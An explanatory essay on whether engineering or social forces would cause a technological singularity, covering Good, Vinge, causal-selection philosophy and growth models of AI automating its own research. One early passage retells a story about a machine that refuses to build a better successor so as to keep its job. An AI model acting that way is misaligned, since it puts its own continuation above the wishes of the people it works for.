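# Whether AI Research or Social Dynamics Would Drive a Technological Singularity

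## The claim and the views it opposes

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which intelligence above the human level makes change so fast or so strange that earlier ways of predicting it stop working. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Most versions depend on an event that sounds purely technical, in which someone builds a machine, or alters a person, to think better than any human. The new mind then develops its own successors.

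In that account, researchers are central, while the companies that pay them, the governments that might stop them and the enthusiasts who have looked forward to the event for decades seem incidental. Whether they really are incidental is a separate question from whether a singularity is likely, and the founding texts are less clear about it than one might expect.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

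The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

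An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine capability that occurs because better systems are better at building their successors. The idea is a little older than the name. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) dates Good's first description of it to 1959 and quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

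Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two, so it is best read as a guess.

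Good's argument has two gaps that matter here. He compared his machine with a single person, but teams and whole industries design computers, and a machine better at this than any individual engineer might still be worse than all of them working together. He also did not show how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to build. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, progress could stall even if the loop exists, which is why later writers turned to growth equations.

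### Vinge's singularity and its four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity the meaning it now usually has. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation about the acceleration of technology in general, but he thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it there would only be a glut of new technology.

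Vinge's case for speed rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these trials much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build his machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

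Vinge listed four ways of getting there:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks may wake up as a superhuman entity, together with the people who use them.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the route through waking computers relies purely on machine research. In the network and interface routes, people are part of the system that becomes intelligent, and the biological route needs no thinking machine. Vinge called the use of networks and interfaces to extend human abilities Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than AI, because the hardest development problems were already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably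 get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and office software that would treat a working group as a "combination organism". Of all these projects, he thought the worldwide Internet was moving fastest and might produce a singularity first.

This is why the claim about research has to include artificial *or transhuman* intelligence. Transhuman intelligence means any intelligence beyond the present human range, whether a machine, an enhanced human or a combination of the two. But this wider wording makes research harder to distinguish from social life, because if the Internet and its users can count as the new intelligence, then what the engineers are building is partly a society.

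### Three schools, and the one that puts research in charge

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, found this annoying and sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Yudkowsky (2007) called one school "accelerating change" and named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Singularity* gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045.

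Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind. In the strong version of this view, nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. On this view, the future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable.

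Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the "intelligence explosion" school. This school holds that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to a total of about ten, including itself, before the process died out. With an average above one, intelligence keeps rising until it reaches physical limits.

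Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady trend in computer hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person would be predicting what a superior mind will do, which the event horizon school says is impossible, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

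Of the three schools, only the intelligence explosion school makes research the driver, because it holds that intelligence applied to designing more intelligence powers the whole process. The accelerating change school relies on the overall curve of progress, which does not depend very much on any particular laboratory's success. The event horizon school treats the creation of superior minds as the major break, but its distinctive thesis is about what people can know in advance. Even in the intelligence explosion school, the research need not be AI research. Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces, and LessWrong Wiki adds genetically altered humans as another possibility.

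Some writers use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) apply both terms to a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". This threshold is higher than Good's, which was the cleverest individual. An intelligence explosion is a mechanism, whereas a singularity is a condition of the world that this mechanism, or perhaps another, might bring about. Defining the two as identical assumes, without argument, that research would drive a singularity.

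The philosopher David Chalmers put the reasoning into a more careful form, which LessWrong Wiki summarises. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, meaning intelligence greater than human; and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is more intelligent still. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something blocks the step. Defeaters could include wars, bans and a loss of investment, and the argument leaves open whether any will occur.

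### The research-first view

The research-first view fills that opening by holding that what people do around the research will not matter much. It is really three claims:

1. Engineering an artificial or transhuman intelligence is the decisive cause of a singularity.
2. Social groups, meaning movements, institutions and cultures, are at most background conditions. The outcome may need them, as a fire needs oxygen, but they are not what causes it.
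3. Histories written afterwards will credit the research.

The claim about histories is a forecast about what historians will write, and they could credit a laboratory for something that would have happened anyway, or overlook the laboratory that mattered. Engineering could also be the hardest step toward a singularity while a government decided whether anyone could take it. Whether engineering would then be "decisive" depends on what that word means, so the word needs to be defined before any evidence can be weighed.

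Searches turned up no single text that defends all three claims, but some authors each come close to one of them.

Vinge comes closest to the claim about engineering. He wrote that the precise cause of the change he expected would be the use of technology to create minds greater than human. Good implied something similar when he concluded that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way", which treats society as the thing being changed.

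Rao's *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* is the text closest to the claim about social groups, though it is hostile to the singularity movement. Rao compares the subculture around the singularity to alchemy and the engineering to chemistry, and looks forward to the chemistry no longer needing the mysticism. But Rao is also glad that the subculture inspired a few talented people to build systems at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies. Rao is therefore criticizing the movement's present usefulness, but grants it some influence on who built what and does not dismiss it as mere background.

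The philosopher Bostrom (2009) wrote that most of the important differences between people today and their forebears are ultimately related to technology. A historian who agreed would probably explain a singularity the same way. However, Bostrom was describing the past, and "technology" is much broader than research.

The writings of Good and Vinge fit poorly with the idea that society is only background. Good worried that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", his joking unit for a thousandth of the economist J. M. Keynes's estimated value to the world, or about a hundred million pounds. He thought even that sum might be hard to raise without first building the machine. He hoped that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would have made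 some funders more willing to pay.

Vinge's argument that nobody can stop a singularity is itself about social behaviour. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else gets there first. He called the outcome an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness and of the possibilities inherent in technology, which makes one of its two causes social. A defender of the research-first view can fairly reply that competition is present everywhere and always, and so is a background condition rather than a driver, but this works only if competition really is that constant.

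### Four rival claims

The rivals do not exclude one another, and they attack the research-first view in different places.

One opposing view is that the economy drives a singularity, with customers and investors pushing AI research forward and directing it toward what is profitable. *The question of urgency*, from the futurist think tank Transpolitica, lists demand as one of three kinds of factor behind improvements in AI, on the grounds that leading-edge AI can now make the difference between commercial success and failure. It does not say that demand outweighs the other two. Manufacturing also plays a part. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software could sustain alone from a "full-stack" one that also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology and chip production, where building new plants causes the longest delays.

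A second rival view is that societies themselves become more intelligent. The mind that surpasses the human level would be a collective of people, their tools and the connections between them, so it would be a mistake to look for a single inventor. Vinge's network route already allows for this.

Others hold that a particular movement brought the singularity about by wanting it and drawing talented people towards it. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) describes the Singularity as the guiding metaphysical desire behind the push to general AI. Davis takes a social constructivist view of technology, on which social forces shape what people build. He also argues that AI development helps to establish the business corporation as the seat of social authority, so the essay also gives some support to the rival economic explanation. This view differs from the jibe, which Yudkowsky complained about,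 that the singularity is "geek religion", since a movement could deserve that label and still have changed who builds what.

The last opposing view is that political choice drives a singularity, with governments and publics deciding whether it happens, when, and in what form. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* uses the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's image of a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push determines which valley it falls into. It urges people to act before the emerging singularity passes beyond human influence. Vinge denied that governments could prevent a singularity, but he used a similar image of an avalanche set off by small things. He wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions even if it is not clear what the right nudge would be.

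## What it means to call one cause decisive

An intelligence explosion would need both research good enough to start it and a society that pays for that research, or at least allows it. People who hold the research-first view can accept this and still call research the cause and society a background condition, but they need a reason for treating two necessary things differently. Philosophers call this kind of choice "causal selection" and have disagreed about it since the nineteenth century.

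### The cigarette and the oxygen

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event is the whole collection of conditions that produce it. *Causal selection in context* (2025), a paper on how scientists decide which causes to mention, quotes his remark that there is no "scientific ground" for separating the cause from the conditions. On Mill's view, people who single out one condition as the cause are only showing what interests them. If he was right, a programmer who credits a singularity to an algorithm and an economist who credits it to investment might agree on every fact about how it happened.

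The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, writing in 1959, took the everyday habit of naming one cause more seriously, since courts have to decide who caused what. *Causal selection in context* uses their example of someone who starts a forest fire by dropping a burning cigarette. The fire needs the oxygen in the air just as much, but everyone names the cigarette as the cause. Hart and Honoré explain that people look for whatever departs from the normal course of things, a view that the book review *Kolja Ehrenstein, Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences* discusses under "normality theories" of causation. Air always contains oxygen, but forest floors do not usually have burning cigarettes on them. In a factory that deliberately keeps oxygen away from its sparks, investigators would call an oxygen leak the cause of a fire because the leak would be abnormal.

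This test can support either side of the singularity question. Where companies spend heavily on AI every year, money is like the oxygen and a breakthrough is like the cigarette. In 1965, Good doubted that anyone would put up a hundred million pounds for his machine, so a willing funder would have been the abnormal factor. If every government but one banned the research, people would probably blame the one that allowed it. Abnormality is a good guide to what people will notice, and psychologists have run experiments on how much it shapes their judgments. But the factor whose removal would change the most may be a normal one.

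### Causes that actually vary

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tried to answer Mill with a firmer criterion than what people find surprising. He wrote about biology, where geneticists single out genes as the causes of an organism's traits even though the rest of the cell is just as necessary. Waters proposed asking which causes vary within a population. A cause that varies among the members and accounts for differences between them is an "actual difference-maker". A cause that would change the outcome if it varied, but is the same in every member, is only a potential one.

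Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets out the full definition. A factor X is *the* actual difference-maker for an outcome Y in a population if four conditions hold:

- X causes Y.
- Y actually varies within the population.
- X goes on causing Y in the same way whatever values the other varying factors take there.
- The variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y, so that giving every member the same X would make them all alike in Y, and evening out any other factor would change nothing.

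If evening out X would change some of the Y values but other factors matter too, X is only *an* actual difference-maker.

The standard example is eye colour in fruit flies. Many things affect a fly's eye colour, but in the population that geneticists used for their classic experiments, only one of the relevant genes differed from fly to fly. That gene was the actual difference-maker, and this is a fact about the flies that doesn't depend on what interested the geneticists.

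Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepted all of this but denied that it refutes Mill. Eye colour may also depend on whether some protein is available later in the fly's development. Every fly in the experiment had the protein, so it was not an actual difference-maker, but it would have been one in a population where some flies lacked it. What counts as the cause therefore depends partly on which population is chosen.

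This objection seems right, and it matters a great deal for AI. Among laboratories in one city with the same laws, investors and chip suppliers, whatever puts one ahead will probably be something about its research. Among countries whose scientists all read the same journals, the main differences will be in money and law. Each comparison will reveal a real difference-maker, and neither finding will refute the other.

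Weber also objects that the definition does not cover single cases. In an experiment that helped to crack the genetic code, Matthaei and Nirenberg gave a cell extract an artificial RNA containing only one of the usual four bases. The RNA sequence did not vary, so it was not an actual difference-maker, yet biologists would describe its role exactly as they would in an ordinary cell. Waters could reply that nobody would give genes a special role if all cells were like this. The problem is harder to avoid for a singularity, because the first one would be a single event with no others to compare it with. Anyone applying Waters's test would have to imagine other cases and decide which of them count.

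### Stability, proportionality and specificity

The philosopher James Woodward treats X as a cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y, and many factors pass that test. In 2010 he described three properties that help distinguish them, which *Causal selection in context* lists as stability, proportionality and specificity.

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. An algorithm that would lead to superhuman AI under almost any government and in almost any economy would be a stable cause. If it would do so only in a rich country with cheap electricity and no regulator, the relationship would be fragile, and a good explanation would have to cover the country's conditions in detail.

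Proportionality means describing the cause with the right amount of detail. If any of a dozen algorithms would have worked, it is misleading to credit the one someone used. But "AI research" may be too broad, since most AI research would presumably make no difference. Similarly, naming a particular investor's cheque as the cause is too narrow if any cheque of that size would have worked.

A cause is specific to the degree that it gives fine control over its effect. A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, but its dial selects among stations, so the dial is the more specific cause of what people hear. On Woodward's definition, as Weber reports it, a specific cause has a number of possible states, and different states of the cause mostly lead to different states of the effect. Some cells can cut and rejoin the copy of one gene to make several hundred different proteins,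 but changes to the gene's sequence could yield vastly more, so the sequence is the more specific cause.

This property gives the research-first view its best philosophical support. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses it to examine biologists' distinction between "instructive" causes and "permissive" ones, such as a protein whose presence triggers the formation of an entire body part. Funding looks permissive because doubling it may bring the same machine sooner, whereas changing the design gives a different machine.

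But society does more than supply money. Companies choose what to train their systems for, and lawmakers can rule out some designs. These choices also have many possible options, but counting the options is not enough. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) shows that the specificity of a cause is not well defined until someone specifies how probable each of its states is. Researchers could build a million kinds of machine, but if nearly all researchers would choose the same kind, their choices control very little in practice.

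Weber found a similar difficulty in biology. Transfer RNAs bring amino acids to a growing protein according to the genetic code. An experimenter who could swap them at will could make a huge range of proteins from the same gene, so on Woodward's definition they look about as specific as the gene itself. Weber therefore counts only interventions that could also result from natural processes and that the organism would survive. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* likewise measures specificity over a relevant range of biological possibilities and leaves out states that are only physically or logically possible. Applying the same restriction to a singularity would mean counting only changes in research or in society that could realistically happen.

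Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this answers Mill's objection to singling out one cause. Lauren Ross, whose work *Causal selection in context* discusses, holds that people's purposes determine which property matters and that the facts then determine which cause has it. *Causal selection in context* argues, however, that the purposes are not independent of the causes, because scientists tend to aim at the kinds of control that their existing methods can give them. An AI laboratory can test a new algorithm in an afternoon but cannot do the same with a new legal system, so its staff may well come to find algorithms more explanatory than laws.

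### Why research has no fixed share

There is generally no correct way to divide the cause of a singularity into percentages, such as 80% research and 20% society. A small example shows why.

Suppose research quality and resources both rise from 1 to 10, and output is their product. Output then rises from 1 to 100, a gain of 99, whichever input rises first. If research rises first, it adds 9 by raising output from 1 to 10, and resources then add 90 by raising it from 10 to 100. If resources rise first, they add 9 and research adds 90.

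| Way of dividing the gain of 99 | Research | Resources | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rises first | 9 | 90 | 0 |
| Resources rise first | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 49.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Each rises alone from the starting point | 9 | 9 | 81 |

The remaining 81 in the bottom row comes from having both good research and plenty of resources, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

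Measuring output on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same, makes the credit independent of which input rises first, but only if the inputs multiply together. Research and resources each multiply output by ten, so each gets half the credit. If output instead equalled the smaller of the two inputs, the input that rose first would add nothing and the other would get all the credit, on any scale. Even when the inputs multiply, the split is equal only because both rose tenfold. If resources had risen a thousandfold, they would have got three quarters of the credit, although neither input would work any differently.

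Geneticists had faced this problem in arguments about nature and nurture. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) is the classic treatment. Lewontin wrote that if two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. When causes interact, a single result can't be divided into parts that each come from only one cause.

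Statisticians usually respond by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height came from genes. Lewontin objected that the answer describes one population at one time and does not explain how the causes work. A trait can be completely heritable in a population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why some inherited metabolic disorders can be treated.

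The multiplication example behaves in the same way. Suppose there are four AI projects, one for each combination of research at 1 or 10 and resources at 1 or 10. Their outputs are 1, 10, 10 and 100. In a standard analysis of variance, research would account for about 37% of the variation, resources for 37% and their interaction for 25%. If every project had resources of 10 instead, research would account for 100% of the variation, although the formula is the same.

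Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. The variance of those four outputs is about 1,635. If every project has research of 10, the variance rises to 2,025, because differences in resources matter more when research is good. Lewontin described the same effect with genes and temperature, to correct the belief that genetic variance is what would remain if everyone had the same environment.

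Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where the effects simply add. In those cases, better research brings the same gain at every level of resources, so a comparison within one population shows the size of that gain in all of them. Even then, the share of the variation attributed to each cause depends on how much research and resources vary. The effects seem unlikely to simply add in AI, since a good idea achieves little without computers to run it on. More than thirty years later, Northcott also concluded that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure the strength of causes.

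One of Lewontin's examples fits AI better than the bricks do. Genes affect skin colour, and some employers discriminate by skin colour, which lowers people's incomes. Economic success would then appear heritable in the statistics, even though the employers cause the lower incomes. Similarly, an impressive research result may attract investors, who pay for more chips. Someone who credits the research with all the progress that follows is also crediting it with what the investors contributed.

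### Whether, when and how

Even without assigning each cause a share of the outcome, one can vary a single factor over a realistic range and ask whether a singularity still happens, when it happens, and what results. A factor is a difference-maker if it changes any of these within a stated range of cases. It can change one without changing the others.

Weber retells a case of this kind that the philosopher David Lewis worked on. Suzie and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzie's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore affected when and how the bottle broke, but not whether it broke. A laboratory that beat an equally capable rival by a month would be in Suzie's position, though it would take evidence to show how replaceable particular groups are.

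In *Causes as Difference-Makers for Processes*, Loew similarly separates causing an outcome from helping to determine how it happens. How a bottle breaks hardly matters, but how a singularity happens could matter more than anything else, because that includes whether the new intelligence is a machine or an enhanced human, who controls it, and whether it is as docile as Good hoped.

The range has to be realistic because almost anything can make a difference if it varies widely enough. Weber borrows the example of a student who fails a test after a late night of drinking. She also would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher or if gravity had stopped, but only the possibility of not drinking is worth her considering. Similarly, an asteroid strike would prevent a singularity, but nobody would conclude that the absence of asteroids drives AI.

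Now suppose a key research result would raise a society's research quality from 1 to 10, while its resources stay at 10 with or without the result. A singularity arrives once yearly output has added up to 1,000. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The singularity takes ten years with the result and a hundred without it. The result accounts for the whole ninety-year difference, because society is the same in both cases.

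The answer changes if research quality is 10 everywhere and the societies differ. A society that provides resources of 10 reaches a singularity in ten years, and one that provides 6 takes about seventeen. A society that bans the work provides no resources and does not reach one while the ban lasts. In this case, society accounts for the whole difference in outcomes.

Both comparisons are correct, but each holds fixed the factor that the other varies, so neither can show that the fixed factor is unimportant. Whether a cause prevents the singularity or only delays it also depends on the deadline. Without the key result, the singularity still comes after a hundred years, so the missing result prevents it within this century but only delays it in the long run. A ban that ends after twenty years also delays it.

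The ninety-year figure holds only if nobody else ever finds the result. If another group found it five years later, the singularity would arrive after fourteen and a half years, a delay of four and a half years. The society that provides resources of 6 would lose more time than that. With different numbers, research would matter more, so the argument depends on how much each factor could realistically vary.

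To show that research is decisive, one has to show both that a breakthrough would matter a great deal and that nearly all societies with the same opportunity would take it, at nearly the same speed. Vinge's claim that competition would defeat any ban supports the second point. If he is right, a society that successfully forbids the research is too unlikely to count against research being decisive. But his claim is about how governments and companies behave, so no result from an AI laboratory could establish it.

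## How AI research could accelerate itself

Good assumed a machine that could outdo every human engineer. Economists who study the question today start from a weaker assumption, that AI systems can do part of the work of AI research. Their discoveries can be used to build successors that can do more of the work. If this feedback were strong enough, AI would improve faster and faster even without more researchers or chips.

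This is the best technical case for the research-first view because it gives a reason the people around the research might stop mattering, rather than assuming they never mattered.

### Once around the loop

In the research loop, more capable AI finds better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built on a language model, has already completed part of this loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve discovered ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. A developer could use the time saved to train a slightly better model, which might then find a slightly bigger saving.

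AI research can accelerate itself only if AI systems increase the amount of research done, that research produces better algorithms, and those algorithms produce a more capable system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little compute, meaning calculation on chips, it takes to train a system to a given level. Better algorithms have cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. Humans did most of that work, but AI systems now help with it.

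Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement. They therefore ask when AI would show "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. Unlike Good, they don't think an explosion would be certain even if AI did all the research, because new ideas may get harder to find.

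### How human researchers drop out of the equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote down an equation for how research improves a technology, and most recent work on the research loop starts from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of the technology, which for AI can be the efficiency of its algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they get in each other's way. The exponent β is above zero and measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances.

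Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%, so growth gradually slows toward zero. To keep growth steady, the workforce has to grow by about 64% with every doubling. Somebody has to train, hire and pay those researchers, so progress depends partly on society as long as humans do the research. Jones thought that population growth had kept technology growing in the past.

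Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how the equation changes. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of labour is therefore the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

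With the same values as before, each doubling of A now *raises* the growth rate by about 15%, even with no added chips. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β were 0.9 instead, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13% and there would be no explosion. Growth accelerates exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

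Whitfill and Wu include human researchers in their model, where total labour is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies that the available compute can run. In a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and 1,000 equally good AI researchers, doubling the human staff would increase total labour by half. Once algorithms are a hundred times more efficient, the same compute can run 100,000 AI researchers, and doubling the human staff would increase total labour by only about 1%. The model's condition for an explosion also does not include the number of humans.

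After full automation, laboratories with large and small human workforces would follow almost the same path, so workforce size would no longer make much difference. In this sense, society would become a background condition. Compute would still matter, because more of it makes everything happen sooner. Whitfill and Wu hold it fixed only because they want to study the short run.

The substitution also treats adding AI researchers as equivalent to adding human ones. Copies of one model would share its blind spots, so a thousand of them might duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would. On the other hand, a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less able ones, while every copy of an excellent AI researcher is equally able. Nobody knows whether this advantage would outweigh the duplicated work.

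Ord adds that this is really a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

### How long each generation takes

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple version of the idea that infinitely many improvements could fit into a few years. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. Suppose AIs take over the work of keeping up the doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, so computing speed would be infinite after four years.

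Ord doubts that anyone working on these mathematical models expects an actual infinity, and he treats a curve that goes to infinity as a sign that the model will stop fitting before that point. He also shows that such curves are harder to get than the equations suggest. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A developer trains an AI model, uses it to do research, and then trains the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

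His theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity in the mathematical sense, where capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one. If either condition fails, there is no singularity.

Suppose that successive generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. If the times instead shrink as in Solomonoff's series, a singularity can occur even if the improvements get smaller. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would be enough, because their sum grows without limit. How quickly each system can produce the next therefore matters more than how much it improves on the last.

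Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the process that prints the finest features on today's chips could take decades, and improving a large model's initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly. Delays that people impose, such as safety tests between models, would also lengthen generation times.

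A minimum generation time rules out a singularity but not very fast progress. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no generation can take less than three months. After three and three-quarter years, computing speed has doubled four times, and from then on it doubles every three months. By the end of the tenth year it has doubled 29 times, making it more than 500 million times faster. Ord likewise thinks AI might grow faster than exponentially for a period, settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off. He warns that even a plain speed-up could be dangerous, since research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

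His results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, yet this pattern would never reach a singularity. No one can be sure from a few years of data that a loop will keep accelerating, either.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use data from current AI to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Their answer depends on three numbers, each of them an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same:

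- The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1%.
- The research gain is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The capability gain is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

Multiplying them gives the strength of one full trip around the loop. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates by itself.

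They put the return to research at about 1. One estimate is that algorithms became three times more efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the amount of compute for experiments also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that puts results from many tests on a single scale. The data imply a capability gain of about 6.5, which means doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

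For the product to exceed 1, the research gain has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to give the company about 15% more research for the same inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop's actual strength is well below 1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. A strength of 1 would require about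 15% per point, which would have made the same engineers about nine times as productive.

A loop of this strength still adds to progress. If a human researcher makes algorithms 1% more efficient, the feedback eventually adds another 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.4%. The loop then dies out unless more improvements come from outside it, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction when each event triggers fewer than one more on average.

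The estimate is very uncertain, and its errors do not all bias it in the same direction. The survey of engineers comes from the document Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not exactly match the 16-point difference. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs more than engineers, so making them four times as productive does not quadruple research output. These last two problems suggest that the true figure is below 0.59.

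But 9% is an average over a year or more in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is over the threshold. The result also depends on the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates ranging from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. With 1.89 in place of 1, the loop would have a strength of about 1.1. These studies do not all measure research in the same way, but the comparison shows how easily the conclusion could change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but might soon.

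### What the AI companies have measured

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues compile several of the companies' figures and a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much more productive staff think Claude makes them | Anthropic, surveying its own staff | About 4 times |
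| How much more productive technical workers think AI makes them | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Lines of code that each engineer adds per day | Anthropic, for its own engineers | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude makes better research decisions than humans | Anthropic | 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 |
| Share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |

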